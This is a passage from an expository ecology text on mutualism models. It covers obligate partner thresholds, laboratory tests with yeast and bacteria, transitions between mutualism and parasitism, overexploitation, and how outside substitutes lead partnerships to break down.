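Solving for Nj gives the smallest partner population that keeps the dependent species from declining:

Nj > m·h/(B − m)

With m = 0.1, h = 100 and B = 0.5, this minimum number of partners is 10/0.4, or 25. If B is less than or equal to m, no number of partners is enough.

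With exactly 25 partners, even a tiny dependent population only holds steady, and a larger one needs more partners to do so. If the number of partners stays fixed, 30 of them sustain 15 dependents, 100 sustain 150, and 1,000 sustain about 355.

The dependent species needs at least 25 partners to persist, but that floor does not keep partners above 25, because the needs of species i do not appear in the growth equation for species j. If there are 1,000 partners and a disease kills 900 of them, the dependent species still settles at 150, more than two fifths of its former level. Its persistence would come into question only after the loss of 975 partners. If partners fall to 20 and stay there, the dependent species dies out and the partners persist without it. Dependence can protect a partner only if it leads the dependent species to do something that raises the partner's growth, which would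 require a separate term in the partner's equation.

What happens after a collapse depends on how numerous the partner is by itself. If the facultative partner, species j, has r = 0.1, it settles at 100 without help. That is above the floor of 25, so a few returning members of species i can always multiply. If they also help species j, with B = 0.5 and h = 100, the two species end up at about 314 and 479, and there is no lasting threshold. If r for species j is only 0.01, it settles at 10 by itself and the threshold returns, because species j needs help from species i to reach 25, and species i can't survive until species j gets there. Hale and Valdovinos likewise find that thresholds matter most when the obligate partner's growth rate is very negative or the facultative partner's is close to zero.

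### Three causes of collapse

When a pair of mutualists is in decline, one species is often rare and the other common. Hale and Valdovinos distinguish three reasons for the decline, and the right response depends on which applies.

| Cause | Rare species | Common species | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A species is too rare to attract service | declines despite plentiful partners | may persist if facultative | add to the rare species |
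| A partner is too rare to give enough service | may be growing | declines | add to the rare species |
| A partner is so common that it overexploits the other | declines | may still be growing | make the numbers more equal |

Plants too scattered to attract pollinators are an example of the first cause. The growth equation omits this effect because its benefit term depends only on the number of partners. Multiplying the benefit by Ni/(20 + Ni) adds the effect, so that a plant in a stand of 20 gets half the benefit it would in a very large stand. With 900 pollinators, m = 0.1 and B = 0.5, the plant population now grows only if it starts with at least 6 or 7 plants. More pollinators would barely change that number. Hale and Valdovinos describe this as the most obvious kind of Allee effect but the least common kind of threshold in models of mutualism. They cite Forsyth's work on the Haleakalā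 silversword, a Hawaiian plant whose seed set depends on its density.

The second cause operates in the worked pair, the two obligate species at 262 each with B = 0.5. If a disease leaves only 5 of species 1 but spares species 2, the survivors of species 1 have plenty of partners and hardly any crowding, so they increase at first by about a quarter a year. Species 2 crashes because it is very crowded and now has almost no help. After about 22 years, species 1 has climbed to 25 and species 2 has dropped to around 33. There are now too few of species 2 to keep species 1 growing, and both decline to extinction.

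If 10 individuals of species 1 had survived the disease instead of 5, both species would have recovered. So adding five individuals to species 1, the rare species, just after the disease, when it already seems to be recovering, would save species 2, the common one. Hale and Valdovinos call this goal counter-intuitive, and a conservation agency with a limited budget might well spend its money on the species in visible decline. Adding individuals to species 2 would help much less, because it is crowded and has too few partners to support its current numbers.

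A model of overexploitation needs a cost term, which the next section adds. Overexploitation is the only one of the three in which more of the common partner does harm, so it matters whether a rare, declining species is getting too little service or has too many partners. To find out, one could exclude some of the partners from a few plots for a season. If the rare species does better in those plots, it has too many partners.

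### Laboratory tests

Microbes are convenient for testing thresholds because an experimenter can start many identical cultures at different densities and see which survive. Shou, Ram and Vilar (2007) describe a well-known obligate pair of yeast strains in *Synthetic cooperation in engineered yeast populations*. *A new flavor of synthetic yeast communities sees the light* explains that one strain has lost the ability to make adenine and overproduces lysine, while the other has lost the ability to make lysine and overproduces adenine. A few genetic changes were enough to make two previously unconnected populations depend on each other. When cultures of this pair evolved in the laboratory, they became better at surviving reductions in density. The threshold can therefore change as the partners evolve, although the equation treats it as fixed.

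Overproduction of the exchanged nutrients seems to affect whether two partners can sustain each other. Yeast strains with complementary defects had appeared unable to keep each other alive, but *Spontaneously established syntrophic yeast communities improve bioproduction* reports several pairs that do so without being designed to cooperate. The two strains were about equally common in some of these pairs, while one heavily predominated in others. Most pairs with complementary defects may fall below the critical benefit, while a few exceed it. Pairs could also fail because their cultures start below the threshold, and whether a single culture grows can't distinguish between these explanations. *A molecular toolkit of cross-feeding strains for engineering synthetic yeast communities*, whose experiments included 60 yeast pairs, found in its models that the strains' starting ratio and the rate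 at which they produced the exchanged nutrients had the most influence on the outcome. These correspond roughly to the starting point on the plot and to B.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial coordination in a mutually beneficial bacterial community enhances its antibiotic resistance*, looked directly for a threshold. They used two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The first can digest lactose and releases by-products that feed the second, which can't use lactose. The second makes an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic ceftriaxone, which would otherwise kill the first. In a medium with ceftriaxone, and with lactose as the only carbon source, the two strains grew together but neither grew alone.

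Li and colleagues then loaded mixtures of both strains into a chamber 1.6 millimetres wide and compared the number of bacteria after 20 hours with the number at the start. They estimated density from the brightness of the strains' fluorescent proteins and reported it on the scale of optical density, a measure of how cloudy a culture is. Communities had almost no chance of growing from a starting density below 1.0, and a chance close to 100% above 2.0. Between those values, the chance rose with density. There were 20 samples below 1.0, 11 between 1.0 and 2.0, 12 between 2.0 and 3.0, and 3 above 3.0. The contrast between low and high densities is convincing, but the threshold is known only to within a factor of two, which Li and colleagues attribute to handling and image-processing errors.

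Survival depended on where the strains grew as well as on total density. In one community that started at a density of about 2.5, numbers fell for the first eight hours, which by itself should have made collapse more likely, but then growth resumed. By then the resistant bacteria had multiplied near the inlets where the antibiotic entered, while the lactose-digesting strain survived in the centre. Li and colleagues also describe earlier work by Kim and colleagues, in which a community of three strains failed when uniformly mixed and grew best when a particular distance separated the strains. The growth equation assumes that individuals meet at random, so it can't represent this kind of protection.

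The obligacy of these two strains depends on conditions. Without the antibiotic, the lactose-digesting strain can grow alone but the resistant strain still can't, so the resistant strain becomes a parasite of the lactose-digesting one. *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism* (Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar range of relationships in yeast, which the next section describes.

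The fold has a good laboratory test, but with one kind of cell rather than two partners. *Allee dynamics* (Bose, Pal and Karmakar, 2017) describes an experiment by Dai and colleagues on yeast that feeds on sucrose. The cells release an enzyme that breaks the sucrose down outside them, and they share the resulting sugars, so each cell grows slowly when it has few neighbours. Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities and diluted them into fresh medium every day. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics determines the fate of social microbial populations* (2013) describes a related experiment that diluted yeast 667-fold once a day, so a culture had to double more than nine times between dilutions to maintain its numbers.

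As Dai and colleagues increased the daily dilution, the cultures settled at lower densities and then collapsed. They also tested for warning signs of collapse. Close to a fold, a population takes longer to recover from disturbances (see the last column of the first table above), so its fluctuations grow and each day's density is more similar to the previous day's. Bose and colleagues reproduced both signs in a simulation of 500 populations. In one version of their model, the population collapses when a mortality coefficient exceeds about 6.1, and a few survivors can't re-establish it until the coefficient falls below 3.

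Together these studies support the main parts of the theory, but none covers all of them. Dai and colleagues gradually pushed a population past a fold bifurcation, but its cells cooperated with one another rather than with a separate partner. Li and colleagues used two strains that needed each other, but varied their starting density rather than the strength of the benefit. Vet and colleagues followed a pair through collapse and recovery, but in a simulation.

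There is even less evidence from larger organisms. Hale and Valdovinos write that thresholds have received more empirical attention than the theory's other predictions, but still too little. They name fruit-eating animals and the plants whose seeds they spread, and leaf-cutter ants, which feed on a fungus they grow in their nests. *Mathematical Modeling on Obligate Mutualism* (2011) models young colonies of these ants and identifies starting numbers of ants and fungus from which both die out, even when a stable state exists. The division of labour among workers also matters. The model could reasonably be tested against laboratory data, but those data were growth rates of ants and fungus, which test the growth terms more directly than the threshold.

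### Chance near a threshold

In the equations so far, a pair above its threshold is safe. Real populations fluctuate, because individuals die or reproduce at random and because some years are worse than others. If these fluctuations take a pair below its threshold, it will probably go extinct.

*Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews how long populations last under such fluctuations. If the environment is stable and only individual births and deaths are random, the average time to extinction increases exponentially with the carrying capacity, so large populations hardly ever die out on timescales that ecologists care about. Environmental variation greatly shortens this time. If bad conditions persist for long enough, a large population may be no safer than a small one.

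With a strong Allee effect, chance fluctuations can lead to extinction by carrying a population down to a critical size above zero. Ovaskainen and Meerson report that the average time to extinction depends mainly on how long it takes chance to carry the population from its carrying capacity to that size. As B declines, the obligate pair becomes more vulnerable because the distance to the threshold shrinks and disturbances last longer.

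Suppose about half of each population dies and is replaced every year. At B = 0.5, random births and deaths then make the average size of the two populations fluctuate with a standard deviation of roughly 20. The threshold is 224 below the stable level, or about eleven standard deviations. At B = 0.41, the standard deviation is about 30 and the threshold is only 64 below the stable level, or about two standard deviations. A pair at 0.41 would probably collapse well before B reached 0.40, even though the equation alone would suggest that it still had some margin. These figures assume small disturbances and a constant environment. They indicate the direction of the change but are a poor basis for calculating extinction times, because rare large fluctuations don't follow the same pattern as ordinary ones.

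## When does a helpful partner become a parasite?

Senita cacti rely on a particular moth for pollination. The female pollinates the flowers but also lays eggs in them, and her larvae eat the developing seeds. A fruit with a larva inside contributes no seeds. Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein (2002), in *Population Dynamics and Mutualism*, point out that a partner's benefits and harms usually vary with its numbers, but not necessarily in the same way. When moths are scarce, another moth mainly increases the number of pollinated flowers, but once nearly every flower has pollen, it mainly adds larvae.

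The growth equation has so far had a benefit term but no cost. Take a facultative host with r = 0.1 and s = 0.001, and let each of its N partners lower its per-capita growth by 0.001:

growth per head of host = 0.1 + 0.3·N/(100 + N) − 0.001·N − 0.001·(number of hosts)

| Partners | Benefit | Cost | Net effect | Hosts at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 150 |
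| 73 | 0.127 | 0.073 | 0.054 | 154 |
| 150 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.030 | 130 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | 0.225 | 0.300 | −0.075 | 25 |

When the host has N partners, an extra one adds 30/(100 + N)² to the benefit and 0.001 to the cost. These are equal when 100 + N is the square root of 30,000, so the host gains most at about 73 partners. Each partner beyond that reduces the host's net gain. Total benefit equals total cost at 200 partners, and above 200 the host is worse off than it would be alone. Above about 330, the host can't persist.

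### Two meanings of parasitism

The point at which parasitism begins here depends on which baseline from the first section we use. It begins at 73 partners on a marginal definition, which considers the effect of one more partner, and at 200 on a total definition, which compares the host with one that has no partners.

Mian and colleagues use the marginal definition. Holland and colleagues reject it because a partner past the peak still has a positive effect, though a smaller one. Both definitions are useful. The total effect determines whether the host would gain by losing all its partners, while the marginal effect determines how the two populations respond to a small disturbance and is therefore the one that matters for stability and oscillations.

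An experiment that removes all the partners measures only their total effect. Becks, Gaedke and Klauschies (2025) warn in *Emergent feedback between symbiosis form and population dynamics* that such presence-or-absence tests may be insufficient, and recommend testing how the effect changes with density. With 150 partners in the example above, removing all of them would lower the host population from 130 to 100, which looks like plain mutualism, but removing half of them would raise it to about 154.

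In practice the partner's numbers also depend on the host. Suppose hosts can add up to 0.1 to the partner's per-capita growth, with half of that at 100 hosts, and the partner has the same self-limitation of 0.001. The outcome then depends on how many partners there would be without any hosts:

| Partners alone | Partners together | Hosts together | One more partner | Compared with no partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
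| 10 | 71 | 154 | helps slightly | better off |
| 100 | 156 | 127 | harms | better off |
| 200 | 241 | 71 | harms | worse off |
| 350 | 350 | 0 | – | extinct |

The partner that reaches 200 alone is a parasite by either definition, but it coexists stably with its host, so a partner can become a parasite without causing a collapse. The partner that reaches 350 alone has enough support from elsewhere to drive the host extinct and survive.

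Costs can also be high when partners are scarce. Holland and colleagues give the example of aphids, which feed ants a sugary excretion called honeydew in return for protection. When there are few ants, the cost of making honeydew may exceed the benefit of protection. If the cost in the example above were a fixed 0.05 instead of 0.001 per partner, the host would need 20 partners to break even.

### Collapse by overexploitation

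In the examples so far, each partner costs a host the same amount however many hosts there are. Holland and DeAngelis (2010), in *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, changed this by treating mutualists as consumers of each other's resources, as in models of predators and prey. In the notation used here, their equation is:

growth per head of species i = r + B·Nj/(h + Nj) − C·Nj/(e + Ni) − s·Ni

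The benefit and self-limitation terms are familiar. In the cost term, C sets the most one partner can take, and e is the number of hosts at which it takes half of that. A partner's intake levels off as hosts become plentiful, for the same reason that a bee's visits level off when there are many flowers. The hosts share the loss, so each loses less when there are more of them.

Let C = 0.05 and e = 10, and keep B = 0.3 and h = 100. A hundred partners give each host a benefit of 0.15, however many hosts there are. The cost to each host is 0.05 if there are 90 hosts, 0.25 if there are 10 and nearly 0.5 if there are only one or two. The shared cost therefore creates an Allee effect, because partners that help a common host make a rare one lose far more than it gains.

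Coral animals and the algae inside them exchange resources in both directions, so both species pay the cost. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.001 for both, this two-way model has six equilibria:

- The empty state is unstable.
- Either species can live alone at 100, and both of these states are stable.
- The two species can live together at about 271 each, which is also stable.
- Two saddles separate these outcomes, one at about 17 of species 1 and 137 of species 2, and the other with the numbers reversed.

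Without the cost term, a few newcomers could always join a resident population of facultative partners. With it, if 10 individuals of species 1 arrive among 100 of species 2, they die out. If 20 arrive, both species increase to 271. The group of 10 benefits the residents before dying out, so species 2 rises above 100 and then falls back. Holland and DeAngelis point out this pattern, in which overexploitation can raise a species' numbers in the short term but leaves both species with fewer individuals than they could have had.

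A facultative species survives the loss of a partner it has overexploited, but an obligate one dies out too. Holland and DeAngelis expect overexploitation by obligate consumers to be uncommon.

In a one-way exchange, one species provides a resource and the other a service, as when a plant provides nectar and an insect carries its pollen. The insect may spend time or energy on this, but it gives up no resource to the plant, so Holland and DeAngelis put the cost term only in the plant's equation. Only the insect can overexploit its partner, and one of the two saddles disappears. A few insects can then always establish themselves among plants, but a few plants may fail to establish themselves among many insects.

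Holland and DeAngelis acknowledge that their model predicts something they think is unlikely ever to happen, which is that enough fruit-eating animals could drive a plant population extinct. *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms* (2013) identifies a likely reason for this weakness, which is that the model uses the numbers of each species in place of the resources they exchange. Birds eat fruit rather than trees, and a tree can't lose more fruit than it bears, but in the model the harm to each tree rises without limit as birds multiply. If the partner can never reduce a facultative host's per-capita growth rate by as much as r, the host can always recover from low numbers. Collapse by overexploitation is more plausible where the partner consumes something essential to the host's survival, or where the host's r is small.

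### When the environment changes the balance

The partner's numbers can stay the same while its value to the host changes. Neuhauser and Fargione modelled this in 2004 for plants and mycorrhizal fungi, which live in and around roots and supply minerals in return for carbon. As Hale and Valdovinos describe the model, the fungi raise the plant's equilibrium density but also increase its death rate in proportion to their numbers. Its equation for the plant uses a carrying capacity, K:

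growth per head of plant = r·(1 − Ni/(K + g·Nj)) − a·Nj

Each fungus adds g to the plants' carrying capacity and a to their death rate. Setting growth to zero gives an equilibrium of (K + g·Nj)·(1 − a·Nj/r) plants. Suppose more fertile soil raises K and changes nothing else. Let r = 0.1, g = 0.5 and a = 0.0002. In poor soil, with K = 100, a hundred fungi raise the plant population from 100 to 120. In rich soil, with K = 400, the same hundred fungi lower it from 400 to 360. The first few fungi stop being helpful when K reaches g·r/a, which is 250 here.

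In this model the cost to each plant does not depend on how many plants share it. Hale and Valdovinos report that models with linear costs like this one tend to behave like the simpler saturating models, with stable coexistence and sometimes a threshold, though the populations may oscillate on their way to equilibrium. So the fungus can turn from mutualist to parasite without a sudden collapse. In a two-way consumer–resource model, by contrast, the same species in the same soil can coexist or go extinct, depending on the starting population of each.

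### Two yeasts and seven outcomes

Hoek and colleagues tested the effect of the environment with two strains of baker's yeast. One can't make the amino acid tryptophan but overproduces leucine, and the other can't make leucine but overproduces tryptophan. Each strain leaks what the other needs. They could make the strains less dependent on each other by adding both amino acids to the medium.

Hoek and colleagues diluted the cultures tenfold into fresh medium every day, so a strain had to divide about 3.3 times a day to maintain its numbers. Alone, the tryptophan-dependent strain needed at least 2 micromoles of tryptophan per litre to survive, and the leucine-dependent strain needed at least 32 micromoles of leucine per litre. They grew the strains together at 16 levels of supply, from no amino acids up to 200 micromoles of tryptophan and 1,600 of leucine per litre, always with eight times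 as much leucine as tryptophan. They started the mixed cultures at six different ratios of the strains and followed them for seven days. They then compared each strain's final numbers in the mixture with its numbers alone, as in the total definition.

As the supply increased, the outcomes came in this order:

| Outcome | Effect of growing together |
|---|---|
| Collapse | neither strain survives, even with the other |
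| Obligate mutualism | each survives only with the other |
| Mixed dependence | both gain, but only one needs the other |
| Facultative mutualism | both survive alone and do better together |
| Parasitism | one gains and the other loses |
| Competition | both persist, at lower numbers than alone |
| Competitive exclusion | one strain displaces the other |

The mixture was an obligate mutualism at 1 micromole of tryptophan and 8 micromoles of leucine per litre, and a facultative one at 8 and 64 micromoles. At 32 and 256 micromoles, the leucine-dependent strain was about as numerous as it would have been alone, but the tryptophan-dependent strain was less numerous, which puts the mixture near the boundary between parasitism and competition.

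Their model reproduces this sequence with a single variable, a, for the amino acids supplied. If X and Y are the densities of the two strains, growth for the tryptophan-dependent strain is:

growth per head of X = (Y + a)/(Y + a + 0.12)·(1 − X − Y) − 0.5

The first factor is the amino acid available from the partner and the medium, the second is the room left in the culture, and 0.5 is the loss from dilution. The equation for Y has the same form, but with a slightly lower growth rate and a partner that supplies more amino acid. When a = 0.09, a partner density of 0.2 raises the first factor from 0.43 to 0.71. When a = 0.9, the same partner raises it only from 0.88 to 0.90. The partner becomes a competitor because its benefit shrinks while it still takes up the same amount of room, and neither strain has to change its behaviour.

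The model also predicted how the cultures would approach equilibrium. Hoek and colleagues started mixtures at 48 combinations of population size and strain ratio at each of three supply levels. At the lowest level, the strains quickly reached a ratio of one to one, and then the total population slowly rose to its equilibrium or fell to zero. Cultures that started too small or too unbalanced died out, as expected for an obligate pair near its threshold. At the highest level, the total settled quickly, but the ratio was still changing after five days. An observer could therefore tell which kind of extinction was closer without growing either strain alone, because the total recovers slowly near collapse of the mutualism, while the ratio recovers slowly near competitive exclusion.

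The match between model and experiment is impressive for such a simple equation, but the model did not predict that the leucine-dependent strain would be the more abundant of the two when each grew alone at high supply. The strains are also almost genetically identical and compete for nearly everything. Adding nutrients to a meadow need not turn plants and pollinators into competitors, because they compete for very little. When Hoek and colleagues reduced the overlap between the two species' needs in their model, the range of mutualism grew and some of the other outcomes disappeared, but the remaining outcomes stayed in the same order.

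### When numbers and effects drive each other

In the yeast experiment, the experimenters controlled the environment that determined the relationship. Becks and colleagues argue that populations can also change their relationship through their own densities. Densities affect the costs and benefits of the interaction, which determine whether it is mutualistic or exploitative, and that in turn changes the densities.

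Two species may cycle between mutualism and parasitism. They start out rare and help each other, so both increase. When the first becomes common, its net effect on the second turns negative, and the second declines. The first then loses the benefit it was getting and declines too, until it is rare enough to be helpful again. In one model of this cycle, a species with population N gives its partner a benefit of bN and does it harm of cN², so its total effect changes sign at N = b/c and its marginal effect at N = b/(2c). The populations in the model cycle continuously, along with the benefits and harms.

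The lasting cycles that Mian and colleagues produced also relied on an interaction with both mutualistic and parasitic phases. But a change of sign only makes cycles possible, without guaranteeing them. The pair in the second table that settles at 156 partners and 127 hosts does overshoot slightly, because an extra partner harms the host while an extra host helps the partner. But the oscillation fades so fast that nobody would notice it. *Transitions of interaction outcomes in a uni-directional consumer-resource system* proves that its one-way model has no lasting cycles at all, even though the interaction can be mutualism, commensalism, parasitism or amensalism depending on the parameters. (The model of Becks and colleagues also tracks a separate food supply for each species, so the restrictions on two-variable models don't apply to it.)

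The evidence for changes of sign is better than the evidence for a complete cycle. Becks and colleagues cite treehoppers, insects that ants protect much as they do aphids. The protection levels off when there are many ants, but the harm they do continues to rise. They also cite a gut microbe of the water flea *Daphnia* that alters its host's susceptibility to a fungal parasite. The microbe is harmful when parasites and the flea's resources are scarce, and helpful when parasites are common. Its effect therefore depends on the density of a third species, which a two-species model has to treat as part of the environment. These examples support the first half of the argument, that density affects the relationship. To show that the relationship then changes density, and later reverses that change, researchers would have to measure both over many generations.

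### Trade between a plant and a fungus

A relationship can also change because the partners evolve. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, simulated one plant and one fungus that both need carbon and phosphorus. In each of ten time steps, the plant collects carbon equal to its own size and a smaller amount of phosphorus, while the fungus collects phosphorus equal to its size and a smaller amount of carbon. They trade, and each grows by whichever of the two resources it has less of. If X and Y are their sizes, the plant's growth in one step is the smaller of:

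α·X + ε·Y (its phosphorus) and X·(1 − γ) (its carbon)

Here α is the plant's efficiency at collecting phosphorus, ε is the share of phosphorus the fungus gives away, and γ is the share of carbon the plant gives away. Either share can be negative, which means one organism takes the resource from the other.

A plant can grow faster by giving its fungus some carbon than by keeping it all. Suppose a plant and its fungus both start at size 1, the plant's phosphorus efficiency is 0.2, the fungus can't collect carbon at all, and the fungus gives away half its phosphorus. A plant that gives away 30% of its carbon grows by 0.7 in the first step, when its phosphorus and its remaining carbon are equal. A plant that keeps all its carbon also grows by 0.7, because phosphorus limits its growth. But its fungus gets no carbon and doesn't grow, so in the second step this plant grows by 0.84, while the plant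 that shares grows by 0.99. Cheating therefore slows the plant's growth by leaving it with a smaller partner, even if neither organism punishes cheats or chooses better partners.

Grasso and colleagues ran this for 231 combinations of the two collecting efficiencies, and let the trading shares evolve for up to 2,000 generations. They compared each outcome with what the same organisms would achieve without trading. Stable mutualism evolved in 66% of the combinations. In others, one or both populations went extinct, or parasitism appeared, which they describe as transitory. The 66% is not an estimate of how often real partnerships are stable, because the combinations were evenly spaced and included values that no living species may have. The model also ties each plant to one fungus for life. A plant that shares its fungus with its neighbours would suffer only part of the harm from starving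 it, and might gain more by cheating.

Evolution can also turn an antagonist into a mutualist. Johnson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Coevolutionary transitions from antagonism to mutualism explained by the Co-Opted Antagonist Hypothesis*, modelled a hawkmoth in Arizona whose caterpillars eat two species of *Datura*, plants that the adult moths pollinate. A single caterpillar can strip a plant of its leaves. In the model, the insect begins purely as a herbivore, the plants evolve flowers that it can pollinate, and further evolution of attraction and defence makes the relationship a net mutualism. Both plants and insects end up more numerous.

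### Which predictions could fail?

In *Consumer-resource theory predicts dynamic transitions between outcomes of interspecific interactions*, Holland and DeAngelis (2009) obtained every combination of positive, negative and neutral effects by changing only the parameter values. They presented this as a strength, since real interactions vary so much. But a theory that can produce mutualism, parasitism, competition and extinction might seem compatible with any observation, and if someone fits the parameters after seeing the outcome, the fit is no evidence for the model.

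The models become testable when some parameters are fixed in advance or when only one changes. The yeast model allowed only one order of outcomes as nutrients increased, so it would have been wrong if the strains had gone from competition to mutualism as the medium became richer. Johnson and colleagues based their model's ecological parameters on data and compared the predicted levels of attraction and defence with independent measurements from 89 plants of one species and 33 of the other. The predictions fell within the standard errors, but some of those errors were as large as 40% of the estimate. The comparison also tests the model's account of the present relationship more directly than its account of how the relationship began.

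Ecologists could run a sharper test for overexploitation with microbes by keeping the number of partners at 400 and varying the starting number of hosts. If each partner harms every host by 0.001, as in the first example of this section, the hosts die out from any starting number. If the hosts instead share the harm, with C = 0.1 and e = 100, a very rare host still suffers 0.001 per partner, but the hosts can survive if they start above a threshold of 28. Twenty hosts die out, while 40 increase to about 212. If small and large groups met the same fate, shared harm could not be the explanation. If only the large groups survived, an experimenter would still have to rule out other Allee effects, for example by checking that removing some partners rescues the small groups.

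## What happens when a partner's service can be had elsewhere?

The obligate species in the earlier example needed at least 25 partners because nothing else could make up its shortfall in growth. Real species often have another source. Clover gets nitrogen from bacteria in its roots, for instance, but it can also absorb nitrogen from fertilizer. Call the growth that a dependent species gets from a substitute its outside supply, A. The substitute might be a nutrient in the soil, a new partner, a trait that the species evolves for itself or, in the case of AI systems, a robot that does a person's job. The growth equation becomes:

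growth per head of species i = −m + A + B·Nj/(h + Nj) − s·Ni

A rare population then needs this many partners to grow:

Nj > h·(m − A)/(B − m + A)

With m = 0.1, B = 0.5 and h = 100, as before, the partner floor falls from 25 to about 11 when A = 0.05 and to zero when A = 0.1. Covering half the shortfall removes more than half the floor because each of the first few partners adds more growth than later ones do. Above A = 0.1, the species is no longer obligate. With A = 0.3, its r is 0.2 and it settles at 200 with no partners at all.

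The formula depends only on the difference between m and A, so a species whose need shrinks is in the same position as one that finds a substitute. Some African acacias feed and house ants that drive off browsing animals. When Palmer and colleagues (2008) excluded large herbivores, the trees needed less defence and gave the ants less food and shelter, and the partnership broke down. The trees then did worse because a less helpful species of ant took over.

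### When leaving pays

A species that can live without its partner may still do better with it. To take part in an exchange, a species gives up an amount c, such as the sugar that a plant gives to its fungi. It does better by leaving only if c exceeds the benefit it gets from its partner. With 100 partners the benefit is 0.25, so if c is 0.05 the species gains 0.20 by staying. In this version of the model, the species gets the outside supply, A, whether it stays or leaves, so having a substitute gives it no reason to leave.

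The result changes if the substitute meets the same need as the partner, as the amino acids added to the yeast cultures did. As in the model of those cultures, count the substitute as equivalent to a certain number of extra partners, a, and replace both A and the benefit term with:

B·(Nj + a)/(h + Nj + a)

Without partners, the species gets only its outside supply, A = B·a/(h + a). The table compares the two versions before subtracting what the species gives up in the exchange.

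| Outside supply A | Numbers without partners | Growth added by 100 partners: separate needs | Growth added by 100 partners: same need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

When the substitute meets the same need and the exchange reduces the species' growth by 0.05, the species grows faster without its partners once A exceeds about 0.31. When A is between 0.1 and 0.31, the species could live alone but grows faster with its partners.

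Leaving is beneficial at lower values of A when partners are scarce. With 20 partners instead of 100, it is beneficial once A exceeds 0.12. Similarly, Chomicki and Renner (2017) found that ant-plants, which house ants, had lost this partnership in places where ants were scarce.

### What becomes of the partner

A falling floor does not directly harm the partner. While the exchange continues, the partner gains, because the outside supply makes the dependent species more numerous. In an earlier example, the obligate species was at 314 and its facultative partner at 479. Adding A = 0.1, as a separate need, raises them to about 417 and 503.

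If the dependent species then drops the exchange, the effect on its partner depends on the partner's own r. The facultative partner, with r = 0.1, falls from 503 to 100, the level it reaches alone. An obligate partner dies out. In the pair that settled at 262 each, both species have r = −0.1. If one finds a complete substitute and stops exchanging, the other's population halves in about two and a half years and falls to one individual after about 43.

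Some partners would grow faster if the exchange ended. The single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* houses green algae that supply it with sugar. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that separated the two. Hosts grow faster without the algae in the dark, when the algae can't make sugar, but do much better with them in bright light. The algae grow faster outside the host at every light level. The difference is even larger for the algae in corals, which double in about 3 days when living free but take 70 to 100 days inside the coral. These comparisons leave out some dangers of living free, and Sørensen and colleagues mention that *Paramecium* may protect its algae from viruses and strong light.

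### Routes to breakdown

In 2006, Sachs and Simms described three ways a mutualism can end: a partner may go extinct, become a parasite, or leave to live independently. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) also lists switching to a new partner as a separate process. In the growth equation, a species can remain without its partner only if the outside supply covers the resulting shortfall.

Plants have a long history of abandoning their root fungi or switching to other partners. Most land plants associate with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which supply them mainly with phosphorus. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) asked how often plants had permanently lost this partnership and what had replaced it. They recorded which of 3,736 seed plant species associate with the fungi, placed the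 species on an evolutionary tree and used a statistical model to infer which of their ancestors did.

The common ancestor of seed plants almost certainly had the fungi. Its descendants have lost them 25 times, give or take 8 depending on the version of the evolutionary tree. Some of these plants switched to other partners, such as the different fungi that supply pines and orchids. Others evolved to get nutrients without a partner, by trapping insects, taking nutrients from other plants or growing dense clusters of fine roots.

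Werner and colleagues compared two models of evolution, one in which losing the fungi was independent of having a substitute and one in which the two were linked. The linked model fitted the data far better. Plants with neither the fungi nor a known substitute exist, including some relatives of cabbage, but all of these losses happened within the past 30 million years, whereas pines switched partners more than 200 million years ago. Werner and colleagues suggest that plants with neither tend to go extinct or regain the fungi. Some may also have unrecognized partners. One member of the cabbage family turned out to get phosphate from an unrelated group of fungi.

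The partner floor predicts this pattern, since a lineage can do without the fungi permanently only if something else makes up the shortfall. But Werner and colleagues found that while some plants probably acquired a substitute before losing the fungi, others evolved one only afterwards. An obligate species in the growth equation couldn't survive the interval, so the plants that lost the fungi first presumably lived where they could manage without them for a while, perhaps on rich soil.

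The plant data also support the distinction between substitutes that meet the same need and those that meet a separate one. Having both the ancestral fungi and a substitute was less stable over evolutionary time than having only one. Only 131 species had both the ancestral fungi and ectomycorrhizal fungi, the kind found on pines. Werner and colleagues suggest that the two provide benefits too similar to make keeping both worthwhile. Insects, by contrast, often keep an old bacterial partner after acquiring a new one, possibly because the two come to specialize in different functions.

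The fungi survived these losses because most plants still associate with them. Werner and colleagues checked that their conclusions would hold even if a quarter of the reports in their database were wrong. Their method can show that losses and substitutes go together, but it can't easily identify what triggered a loss millions of years ago. Many of the substitutes suit difficult habitats, such as swamps for insect-trapping plants and very phosphorus-poor soils for plants with clustered roots, so a richer environment need not have been the cause.

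### An outside supply that might end

Legumes such as clover house bacteria called rhizobia in root nodules. The rhizobia turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use, and the plants give them carbon in return. Experimenters can control the outside supply of nitrogen by adding fertilizer. Lau, Weese and Heath (2011), in *Long-term nitrogen addition alters the ecology and evolution of legume-rhizobium resource mutualisms*, summarized the expectation from theory and earlier experiments that plentiful nutrients push such exchanges towards parasitism.

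Weese and colleagues (2015) tested this using six pairs of plots at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan. One plot in each pair had received nitrogen fertilizer for more than two decades and the other none. They isolated rhizobia from nodules in both kinds of plot and grew legumes with them in a greenhouse. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*, plants with rhizobia from fertilized plots produced 17 to 30% less biomass and had less chlorophyll than plants with rhizobia from unfertilized plots.

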